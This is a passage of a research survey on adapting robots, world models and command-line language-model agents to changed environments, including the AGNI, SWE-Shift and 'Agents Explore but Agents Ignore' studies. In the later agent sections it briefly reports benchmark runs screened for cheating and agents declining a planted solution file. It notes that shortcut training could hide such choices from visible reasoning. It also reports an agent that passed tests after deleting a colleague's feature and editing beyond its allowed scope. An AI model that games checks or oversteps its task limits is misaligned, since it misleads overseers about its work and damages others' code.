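On TRON1, the five seconds of practice closed about 69% of the gap to the specially trained policy. As with AdA's first attempt, the score without practice already includes some adaptation, so this figure understates the total effect of adaptation. A long memory also helped more than a short memory combined with a description of the body.

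The same policy coped with damage to real robots. After a knee locked, a Go2 tipped forward but was walking on its other three legs within two to three seconds. When researchers removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before it began moving forward with large swings of its thighs. A wheeled robot switched to walking when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they were released. These demonstrations don't include success rates, so they don't show how reliably LocoFormer adapts.

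Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and people still had to design the space of robot bodies. Li and colleagues found that a policy that maps history directly to actions, as LocoFormer does, generally did worse than one that used their explicit estimates. But they trained that policy on variations of a single robot, so they did not test large-scale training like LocoFormer's.

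### A frozen critic in place of the reward

RMA and LocoFormer prepare the robot for change during training. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an ordinary walking policy and changes its weights after deployment. The robot receives no reward at that stage, so it needs another measure of how well it is doing.

Alfarra and colleagues use the *critic*, a network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the policy. It estimates Q(o, a), the total future reward expected if the robot takes action a after observation o. Engineers usually discard the critic after training, but here it is kept with its weights frozen, and the policy is adjusted to choose actions with higher estimated values. The critic takes the same sensor readings as the policy, so it can run on the robot.

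The basic method, QMAX, stores recent observations and minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/B) Σᵢ Q(oᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)),

where π_θ is the policy with weights θ and B is the number of observations in a batch. Suppose the critic's value for one observation rises from 12 to 14 if a front leg reaches slightly further forward. The update then makes the policy reach further in that situation and in similar ones.

The memory holds about 16,000 observations and takes up only 3 megabytes. Every 128 control steps, the robot draws about 2,000 of these observations and uses them to make one small change to the policy's weights. At 50 steps per second, that is one update about every 2.6 seconds.

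### How an old critic can mislead the policy

The critic learned its values in the old environment. After a shift, the same action may have a different result, and the robot may reach states that rarely occurred in training. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023), which uses critics to choose among a robot's existing gaits, explains that critics tend to overestimate the value of such unfamiliar states.

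Maximizing the estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose five actions are all worth 20, but the critic estimates their values as 17, 19, 20, 21 and 26. The update moves the policy towards the fifth action because the critic overestimates it most, even though it is no better than the others. For this reason, methods that learn from recorded data usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, as *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) explains.

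QMAX also cannot correct such an error, because its loss uses observations and proposed actions but not what happened after the robot acted. In the grid game with swapped buttons, a frozen critic would keep giving the highest value to the button that used to be correct, however often it moved the agent the wrong way.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that a shift affects the critic, but say that in practice the critic remains informative enough to improve the policy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* suggests why this is possible. A policy often fails to use all the information in its critic, especially in states outside its training data, so further updates on those states can help even if the critic learns nothing new. For example, a robot on rocks is often off balance. If the critic still gives higher values to actions that bring the robot upright, the policy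 can get better at recovering its balance.

One experiment supports this reply. Alfarra and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original policy, which should help if the critic's errors do more harm than its correct values do good. With 4 kg attached to a calf, the return fell steadily as the penalty grew, from 16.8 without it to 15.6 at its strongest. With 5 kg, the return fell from 14.7 to 13.3. This is good evidence that the critic was useful for those two loads, but not that it would be useful for every shift. On the Go1, another four-legged robot, QMAX brought no improvement with 7.5 kg on the torso. Alfarra and colleagues also warn that adaptation may work less well if the critic's values are badly wrong.

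### What TEMPO adds

TEMPO changes QMAX in two ways. First, it uses a critic that predicts a probability distribution over future reward, whose average is Q, and favours actions for which this distribution is spread out. With H for the entropy, a measure of that spread, the new loss is

L(θ) = −(1/B) Σᵢ [Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) + λH(oᵢ, aᵢ)], with aᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ) and λ = 0.5.

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of exactly 20 for one action and an equal chance of 15 or 25 for another. Both average 20, but the second has an entropy of 0.69 and gets a bonus of about 0.35. The bonus is meant to keep the policy away from actions that the critic confidently overrates. But Dai and colleagues penalize uncertainty when they train a policy inside their predictive model.

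TEMPO's second change is to fill the memory with the observations that have the lowest estimated values, instead of the most recent ones, and to use the worst of them most often. This concentrates training on moments when the robot is in difficulty. Each observation gets a score of 1/Q, where Q is its estimated value, apart from a tiny constant. If three observations have values of 5, 10 and 20, their scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. TEMPO subtracts the lowest score from each and draws observations in proportion to the results, so it chooses the first about 75% of the time, the second about 25%, and the third almost never.

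Scores can become outdated as the policy improves, much as old evidence can mislead an agent that learns in context. Recalculating the scores did not help in simulation, perhaps because the simulated robot encountered so few kinds of situations.

### How much performance TEMPO recovered

Alfarra and colleagues tested these methods mainly on a simulated Go2 robot under four kinds of shift, each at several levels of severity: slippery ground, rocky ground, a weight on one calf and a weight on the torso. The robot's return on flat ground with no shift was 25.6, which is the baseline for calculating how much of the lost return each method recovered.

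| Shift | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO | Share recovered by QMAX | Share recovered by TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg on a calf | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 12% | 25% |
| 5 kg on a calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 11% | 24% |
| 5 kg on the torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 27% | 49% |
| 7.5 kg on the torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 21% | 38% |
| Rocky ground, 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 22% | 34% |
| Rocky ground, 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 11% | 24% |

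On the roughest ground, TEMPO raised the robot's return by 64%, but this recovered only a quarter of the return the robot had lost. Most of TEMPO's advantage over QMAX came from its new memory. On the same ground, the entropy term alone raised QMAX's return from 9.0 to 10.6, and the new memory alone raised it to 11.3. With the memory in place, the entropy term added 0.1 to 0.5 points across the six conditions.

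Real robots often face several changes at once, so another experiment combined a load with slippery or rocky ground. Over eight combinations, the average return rose from 11.18 to 14.09, a recovered share of 20%. The share was 23% to 50% on rocky ground but only 7% to 14% on slippery ground, possibly because low friction changes the effect of every push against the ground, and a frozen critic cannot learn the new effects.

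A return of 25.6 may not be achievable on rocks. Alfarra and colleagues did not train a separate policy for each condition, so the best possible return in each is unknown. If it were 18 on the roughest ground, TEMPO's recovered share there would be 41% rather than 24%.

Alfarra and colleagues also started from unusually weak policies. To separate adaptation from robustness learned in advance, they trained these policies on flat ground without domain randomization. The policies therefore lost more performance when conditions changed than a typical robot would, which left more to recover. The critic's training also included no rocks or heavy loads. TEMPO still improved a policy trained with domain randomization when they tested it on rocky ground, so its benefit does not depend entirely on the weak starting point.

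### A test on a real robot

Alfarra and colleagues also fixed weights to the two left calves of a real Go2 and let it adapt for four minutes, using only its own processor. This allows about 80 updates on the schedule used in simulation. They then gave the robot five movement commands, with five three-second trials for each, and measured how closely its speed matched the command.

The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. Scores improved for all five commands, with gains ranging from 2 points for walking forward at 0.5 metres per second to almost 15 for walking backward at the same speed. There is no score for the robot without weights, so we cannot calculate how much of the lost performance it recovered. The average gain is 15% of the gap between 89.8 and a perfect 150, which even an unloaded robot would be unlikely to reach.

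The score is a weak measure of walking. Each time step adds exp(−d²) to the score, where d is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. A robot that stood still would average about 102 over the same five commands, more than the adapted robot did. The results show that the robot followed its commands more closely after adapting, but not that it walked well.

### Combining TEMPO with RMA, and returning to flat ground

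RMA estimates the conditions from recent motion, while TEMPO changes the weights, so a robot can use both. Alfarra and colleagues trained an RMA policy with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and at most 1 kg added to or removed from the torso. They then tested it well outside those ranges, with friction of 0.1 to 0.2, torso loads of 5 to 10 kg, calf loads of 3 to 5 kg, and rough ground. RMA's adaptation still helped, and adding TEMPO improved the return further at every severity they tested.

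Changing the network weights could also make the robot worse at walking under its original conditions. To test for this forgetting, Alfarra and colleagues gradually increased the load on the calf or torso while the robot adapted, then removed the load and stopped all updates. With both QMAX and TEMPO, the robot immediately walked on flat ground as well as it did with the original policy. The frozen critic may help, since it learned its values on flat ground and should be most accurate there. The test did not include a return from slippery or rocky ground, where the robot may need a very different gait.

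## Updating a learned world model after the physics change

The frozen critic that guided TEMPO's reward-free updates could not learn that an action now had a different effect. An agent with a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, can learn this from every step it takes, because each new observation shows how wrong the prediction was. In tests from October 2026, updating the world model this way restored almost all of the lost performance on some simulated tasks but only 51% to 62% on another. Prediction improved greatly in both cases, so better prediction did not guarantee an equal recovery in performance.

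### Planning with predicted outcomes

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced a small world model that learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which means that it predicts a compact description of the next image instead of the pixels. An *encoder* turns the current image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A *predictor* takes recent latent states and a proposed action and estimates the next latent state. The agent then plans as follows:

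1. Encode the current image.
2. Draw many candidate sequences of actions at random and predict the latent states that each would lead to.
3. Score the predictions, for example by how close they come to the encoded image of a goal.
4. Draw new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeat.
5. Carry out the first few actions of the best sequence, then look at the result and plan again.

Errors accumulate over a long sequence because each prediction feeds into the next. Replanning after a few actions limits this accumulation, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

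Suppose a change in the controls turns every movement by 90 degrees, so that a command to go right moves the agent up and a command to go down moves it right. The goal is on the right. Plan A, commanding "right", would score 0.3, and plan B, commanding "down", would score 0.9. The old model predicts these scores the wrong way round, so the planner keeps choosing A. Once the model has learned the new effect of each command, the same planner chooses B.

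### How JEPA-TTT updates the predictor

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, applied test-time training to LeWorldModel. Their agent has no goal image and receives no reward after deployment. Instead, it scores predicted states with a *reward head*, a small network that learned before deployment to estimate the task score from a latent state. The planner chooses the sequence with the highest value of

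Σₕ γʰ R(ẑₕ), for h = 1 to 5,

where R is the reward head, ẑₕ is the predicted latent state after h blocks of five actions, and γ = 0.99. The agent carries out one block and plans again.

Only the predictor changes during deployment, while the encoder and the reward head stay frozen. Training uses short windows of experience, each with four images, taken five steps apart, and the actions between them. For a batch of B windows, it minimizes

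L(θ) = (1 / (B·C·d)) Σ_w Σⱼ ‖ẑ_w,ⱼ(θ) − z_w,ⱼ‖²,

where θ stands for the predictor's weights, C = 3 is the number of predictions per window, and d = 192 is the length of a latent state. The target z comes from encoding the image that the agent actually saw. Because the encoder is frozen, the targets don't shift while the predictor learns.

*Dense replay* gets more training data from the same experience by starting a window at every step, rather than only at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, where the agent chose a new block. This gives about five times as many windows. Dense replay keeps them all and draws random batches of 64 from them. The predictor's weights, the stored windows and the optimizer state carry over from one episode to the next.

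### Four tasks and eight changes in physics

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four simulated tasks on 3,000 episodes, then made two different changes to each task.

| Task | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| PushT: push a T-shaped block onto a target | Commands turn by 90° around the agent | The agent moves normally, but the block moves at 90° to the push |
| Two-Room: go through a doorway to a goal | Movements turn by up to 75°, depending on horizontal position ("wave") | The same, depending on both coordinates ("grid") |
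| Reacher: bring a two-joint arm to a set position | Motor commands turn by up to 155°, depending on the joint angles ("joint phase") | Up to 165°, with a different dependence ("harmonic") |
| Cube: move a robot arm to a point above a cube | Each direction of movement also depends on the product of the other two commands ("crosstalk") | Commands act one step late and on the wrong axes ("delayed") |

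The agent then spent 500 episodes under one fixed change, or 150,000 steps in PushT and 25,000 in each of the other tasks. After every 50 episodes, Zhang and colleagues tested the current model on the same 100 separate episodes. They ran each deployment three times. Scores range from 0 to 1. The "best score" is the highest three-run average at any test, and the area under the score curve is the average score over the whole deployment.

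### How much of the score came back

Averaged over the eight changes, the best score was 0.678, compared with 0.267 for the frozen model. The area under the curve was 0.571. Prediction error over five blocks fell by 83%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on 3,000 episodes under each new set of physics. The recovered shares below are calculated from their scores.

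| Change | Score before the change | Frozen model | Adapted, best score | Retrained model | Recovered share | Fall in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, commands | 0.268 | 0.080 | 0.490 | 0.567 | 218% | 89% |
| PushT, contact | 0.268 | 0.127 | 0.619 | 0.632 | 348% | 45% |
| Two-Room, wave | 0.804 | 0.557 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 98% | 89% |
| Two-Room, grid | 0.804 | 0.211 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 99% | 99% |
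| Reacher, joint phase | 1.000 | 0.367 | 0.758 | 0.999 | 62% | 77% |
| Reacher, harmonic | 1.000 | 0.369 | 0.688 | 0.999 | 51% | 82% |
| Cube, crosstalk | 0.644 | 0.257 | 0.628 | 0.638 | 96% | 88% |
| Cube, delayed | 0.644 | 0.172 | 0.643 | 0.653 | 100% | 95% |

The average score before the changes was 0.679, so the average recovered share would be almost exactly 100%. That figure would be misleading because PushT's surplus cancels Reacher's shortfall. The original PushT model was weak and never fully solved the task, and its score rose to 0.360 when it kept training under the original physics. The retrained models did much better on the two altered versions, so these may also be easier for this planner. Measured against the retrained models, which average 0.761, adaptation closed 83% of the gap. Prediction error also fell by 83%, but the individual rows show that this match is a coincidence.

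The best score is also a generous measure, since a deployed agent would not know which of its ten tested versions was best. The area under the curve, which includes the slow start, implies a loss of about 95 points over 500 episodes relative to the retrained models, compared with 247 for the frozen model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered:

| Training method | Best score | Area under the curve |
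|---|---|---|
| Windows at block boundaries only, each used once | 0.497 | 0.368 |
| The same windows, repeated to match the computation of dense training | 0.625 | 0.495 |
| Windows from every step, each used once | 0.671 | 0.548 |
| Windows from every step, drawn at random from storage (dense replay) | 0.678 | 0.571 |

Most of the improvement came from more training and then from the additional windows. Random replay added little to the best score, although it was somewhat helpful earlier in the deployment.

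### Keeping or discarding what the model learned

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates a JEPA world model during planning. It makes one small update after each block of actions, using the five most recent transitions, and usually adjusts the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. It restores the original weights at the end of the episode. In a maze where the agent had a fifth of its normal mass, this raised success from 82.0% to 86.7%. With 20 times the normal damping, success rose from 76.0% to 78.7%, compared with 84.0% under the original physics. The gains were larger on new maze layouts, where adapting the first layer of the predictor raised success from 49.3% to 70.7%.

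On the eight changes above, AdaJEPA averaged 0.297, barely more than the frozen model. Zhang and colleagues had replaced its goal image with their reward head, so this was not a test of the original system. AdaJEPA also had little time to learn, since a 50-step episode allows at most ten updates. A fairer test of resetting compared two versions of JEPA-TTT that made the same number of updates and trained only on windows from the current episode. The version that kept its weights reached 0.729, and the one that reset them reached 0.289.

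This version's score of 0.729 is higher than the main method's 0.678, mostly because it reached 0.939 and 0.915 on Reacher, which correspond to recovered shares of 90% and 87%. It used batches of 8 windows instead of 64, which probably allowed many more updates from the same experience. Updating the predictor can therefore recover more of the performance on Reacher than it did in the main experiment.

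The other comparison was with PPO, which adapted an ordinary policy using the true rewards, which JEPA-TTT did not receive. PPO's best score averaged 0.307. In Two-Room with the wave change, one run found the doorway within 50 episodes, another needed about 350, and the third never found it. A world model learns from every movement, whereas PPO learns little until it finds a better reward by chance. But 500 episodes is very little training for PPO, whose original policies had trained for more than a million steps.

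Keeping the updated weights can hurt performance when the physics has not changed or later changes back. *Library of Hands* (2026) tests both cases and proposes a method that freezes the world model and corrects the action commands instead. JEPA-TTT lost up to 11 percentage points when nothing had changed. When earlier conditions returned, it finished 33.8 points behind the paper's own method, and AdaJEPA did about as badly. Correcting the commands also worked better on PushT's turned commands, but worse in Two-Room, where the correction depends on the agent's position. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) also freezes the model and estimates how the action input has changed.

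### Why better prediction may not restore the score

In Reacher, lower prediction error did not mean higher scores. Under the original physics, the model's prediction error was 1.27 and its score was almost perfect. After adaptation, the errors were lower, at 0.49 and 0.35, but so were the scores, at 0.758 and 0.688. The comparison is rough because the trajectories differed, but high prediction error clearly did not prevent good planning before the change. After PushT's contact change, by contrast, the error fell by only 45%, but the score came close to the retrained model's.

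A planner needs to rank plans in the right order, even if their predicted values are inaccurate. Suppose two plans have true values of 0.5 and 0.6. If a model predicts 0.2 and 0.3, each prediction is off by 0.3, but the planner still chooses the better plan. With predictions of 0.56 and 0.54, the planner chooses the worse plan, although each prediction is off by only 0.06.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the error shared by all candidate plans from the error that affected the differences between them, using four types of world model on four tasks. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. When they carried out plans with LeWorldModel on PushT and Reacher,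 correcting only the shared error worked better, so designers can't assume that one kind of error always matters more.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more direct demonstration by deliberately altering the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. The reward fell from 176 to 98, although the model's predictions on its test data improved slightly. Ordinary training can also improve prediction without improving planning. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained LeWorldModel further without changing the physics. On Two-Room, one-step error fell by 93%, but planning success changed by only −0.7 points, within the noise. On PushT, error fell by 40% and planning success rose by 4.9 points, but almost all of that gain came in the first of five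 rounds of training. Planning success then stayed flat while the error kept falling.

The choice of test data matters too. For Reacher, Zhang and colleagues measured prediction error on movements planned with the frozen model under the new physics. Those plans scored poorly, so they may have included few of the movements needed to finish the task.

The agent's own training data can have the same gap. If the model wrongly predicts that a useful action leads away from the goal, the planner avoids that action and never collects the evidence that would correct the model. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, address this with a second term in the loss:

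L = L_pred + α·L_plan.

L_plan measures how far the candidate plans are predicted to end from the goal. Reducing it makes the model more optimistic, so the planner tries actions it would otherwise reject. If those actions fail, L_pred corrects the model. Across changes in appearance, object shape and physics, this method raised success by 13.5 points over the frozen model when only the predictor was updated, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's loss. On Two-Room with distorted images, both methods did worse than no adaptation. The optimistic version was reset after each task, so whether it helps a model that keeps learning is unknown.

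### Changed goals, appearances and repeated changes

JEPA-TTT cannot adapt to a new goal, because nothing it observes after deployment affects the reward head. If someone moved the target in PushT, the agent might predict the result of every push perfectly and still move the block to the old target position. A planner that uses a goal image can at least receive a new image.

When the environment's appearance changes rather than its physics, the frozen encoder may give a familiar scene an unfamiliar latent state, which the reward head then scores wrongly. The predictor can learn to predict these new states accurately without improving the scores. In their goal-image setting, Wang and colleagues found that updating only the predictor still helped with visual changes, but less than updating the encoder as well.

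Zhang and colleagues studied one lasting change at a time. After a second change, dense replay would still draw from all the old windows. If the second change came after 500 episodes, only a sixth of the stored windows would describe the current physics 100 episodes later. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested the effect of such outdated data on a simulated walker, using a different world model, DreamerV3. When gravity doubled, discarding most of the old data raised the later return from 256 to 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its old data recovered to a return of about 900, while the agent that discarded most of it levelled off at about 716.

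## Command-line agents when their software environment changes

A language-model agent that works in a computer terminal often gets a clearer sign of a change than a world model's prediction error, because a failed command usually prints a message. It also starts with broad knowledge of how software fails, so it could in principle recover within a single attempt, without weight updates. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the software environment of tasks that agents could already solve. All seven models did worse on the changed tasks, and the weaker ones often detected the problem but failed to work around it.

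### How AGNI breaks an assumption

A terminal task consists of a written instruction, an environment (usually an isolated copy of a small computer system), and a grader, which is a set of scripts that check the result. A solution may depend on conditions that aren't stated in the instruction, such as being able to write to the output directory. If that directory becomes read-only, the agent can still complete the task by first restoring write access.

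Singh and colleagues call such a change an *environmental novelty*. It comes without warning to the agent and breaks an assumption that a successful run relied on. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same, and the task can still be solved.

Random changes would test this poorly, since many would not affect the agent and others would make the task impossible. The researchers' pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), therefore starts from successful runs. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in every role:

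1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 analyses these runs and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions they depend on, such as a file's location, an available command or a program's default settings.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, builds each change into the environment, and writes an adapted solution.
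4. The grader checks that the adapted solution passes and the original reference solution fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times with no notice of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show that it dealt with the change, and none may show cheating.

In one changed task, the agent has to start a server in the background. The usual command, nohup, now fails with the message "Operation not permitted", but the server can start without it. One run of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read the log, dropped nohup and completed the task. Another run of the same model kept trying commands that used nohup and failed the task.

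Other changes produce no error. In one task, agents count the log lines that contain words such as ERROR. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, so the usual search reports zero matches. A GPT-5.4-mini run inspected the files' bytes, recognized the encoding and got the right counts. A GPT-5.5 run also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent.

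### How far success fell

The test tasks were pairs of an original task and a changed version, drawn from the collections Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). Each model attempted every task five times. All seven models used the same harness, the software that passes commands and their output between the model and the terminal, with a limit of 32 turns. The table shows the success rate on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

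| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
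| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

The average gap is smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 16.5 percentage points, but models also had lower original scores there. As a share of the original score, the average loss was 37% on Endless Terminals, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Changing the tasks sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Moonshot AI's Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the changed ones. Their order also reversed on Terminal-Bench 2, as did that of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 on Endless Terminals.

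Singh and colleagues selected the task pairs to cover a range of difficulty, measured partly by how much each change hurt GPT-5.4-mini. This may have exaggerated that model's drop compared with Kimi-2.6's, though it doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B fell behind Grok-4.20. The size of the average gap also depends on this selection, so it is not an estimate of how often real software changes make an agent fail.

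The pipeline's reliance on GPT-5.5 could bias the comparison in either direction. The changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, which could put it at a disadvantage. But AGNI discards any change that GPT-5.5 fails to overcome in eight attempts, which leaves out the changes hardest for it. The changes were at least relevant to the other models. Across models and test sets, agents used the changed component in 91% to 99% of their runs, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

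More reasoning before each action had mixed effects. On Endless Terminals, going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only 4 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort. Even with reasoning switched off, it succeeded on 65.5%, more than GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, so differences in reasoning effort can't explain Kimi-2.6's advantage.

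### Telling the agent what changed

An agent can fail because it never works out what changed, or because it can't complete the task even when it knows. To tell these failures apart, Singh and colleagues added a short note to the instruction, describing the change without suggesting a remedy. In the server task, the note could include the fact that nohup won't start servers, but not that the server runs without nohup.

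On Endless Terminals, the note recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task, and these models could usually work around a change once they knew about it. The note did not close the whole gap, so knowing about the change was not always enough.

However, an agent that reads the note first not only skips the diagnosis but can also plan around the change from the start, so it never commits to the old strategy, wastes turns on it or has to clean up afterwards. The 71.7% therefore measures everything an agent gains from advance knowledge.

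### From noticing to revising

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on Endless Terminals to find out where agents failed after undisclosed changes. An agent *recognizes* a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revises* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of all runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. Once GPT-5.5 had recognized the change, it nearly always revised its strategy, while Grok-4.20 did so about 59% of the time.

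The same labels help explain the difference between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6. A "retry" here means repeating a failed method or trying a superficial variant of it.

| Model | Runs with at least one retry | Chance that another retry follows a retry | Runs that end straight after a failed or incomplete step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 14% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 20% |
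| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 16% |

GPT-5.4-mini retried in slightly fewer runs than Kimi-2.6, but once it started retrying it was far more likely to continue. It also stopped too early almost twice as often.

Agents passed more often when they revised after a diagnosis than when they revised without one. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the runs in which it did both and 20% of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 passed 96% and 68%, respectively. This may be partly because changes that are hard to diagnose are also hard to overcome.

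These labels are weaker evidence than the success rates, which come from the grader's scripts. GPT-5.5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors', and it could credit a diagnosis only if the agent's visible reasoning or actions showed it. Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode and GPT-5.5 at high effort, so some of Grok-4.20's diagnoses may not have been visible. The gap in revisions is harder to explain this way, because a revision has to appear in the commands. Because the reasoning modes differed, the comparison also doesn't isolate the underlying models' abilities.

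### Useful information that agents ignore

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to unexpected information that they are free to ignore, unlike an obstacle, which they must eventually deal with. They placed a complete solution in the environment, for example as a file named solution.sh in the working directory, and recorded whether the agent saw it and whether it then opened or ran it.

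On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. The difference was greatest on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where the documentation described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". GPT-OSS-120B saw it in 97.5% of runs but called the command in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognize and investigate relevant information they were not looking for.

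The agents' reasoning is good evidence that they did not leave the solution alone because they suspected a trap or refused to cheat. A second language model checked the runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case of suspicion, and in at most 5% of these runs the agent stated a preference for its own approach. In most runs, the agent either never mentioned the solution in its reasoning or mentioned it and moved on. However, training against shortcuts could discourage an agent from using such a file without leaving any sign in its reasoning.

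When GPT-OSS-120B first saw the file, Engländer and colleagues prompted it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. This raised its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%, and its success rate from 56% to 60%. Higher reasoning effort also raised use, from 11% at the low setting to 37% at the high one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, agents given a dedicated file editor solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had seen.

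Misleading information is also more harmful when it causes no visible error. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the instructions, background information and tool descriptions that agents receive. Making a tool's description false reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran without an error, so the agent had no obvious reason to doubt the description. Similarly, an altered text encoding is harder to detect than a refused command.

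### Newer models and changes in the middle of a task

The seven models in the AGNI tests are no longer the strongest, but related tests of newer models suggest that the problem persists. The ten models that Xu and colleagues tested lost an average of 21.8% of their original score on one benchmark and 26.4% on another. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% and 12.6%, and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the original tasks of the first benchmark (88.0 compared with 84.0), but it lost 46.6% of its score, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4.4%. Each benchmark had only 25 original tasks.

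The losses were much larger when the change came in the middle of a task. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent work for a while, saved its state, and continued from that state both with and without a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, a changed tool interface or a changed goal. They tested 120 scenarios, introducing the change at nine different points in each.

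| System | Success without a change | Success with a change | Successes without a change that were also successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 24% |

All 17 systems did worse after a change. None succeeded in both continuations when the change affected a tool or login session, or when the evidence they had already gathered went out of date. Every scenario had at least one valid solution, so impossible tasks don't explain these failures. But the standard for success was strict. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's repair passed all the original tests, but the run failed because the agent had not checked the current evidence again after its last edits and had changed more code than the task allowed. In another, the agent passed all 39 original tests after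 deleting a feature that a colleague had just added.

Huang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the disclosure experiment. For five systems, they added a notice of the change, then added an updated view of the environment, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. These gains are not directly comparable with the 71.7% recovery in the AGNI tests, because some of the systems had little to recover. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, succeeded in only 13.2% of cases without a change and in both continuations in 4.3% of cases, so even a gain of 6 points would close about two-thirds of the difference. Removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems, which suggests that outdated information in the context was part of the problem.

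An agent's own unnoticed mistakes can also break its assumptions about the code it works on. Like an environment shift, this tests the agent's ability to detect that something is wrong, though it is not a shift in the usual sense. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 programming requests. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. The models completed 51% of the chains on average, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

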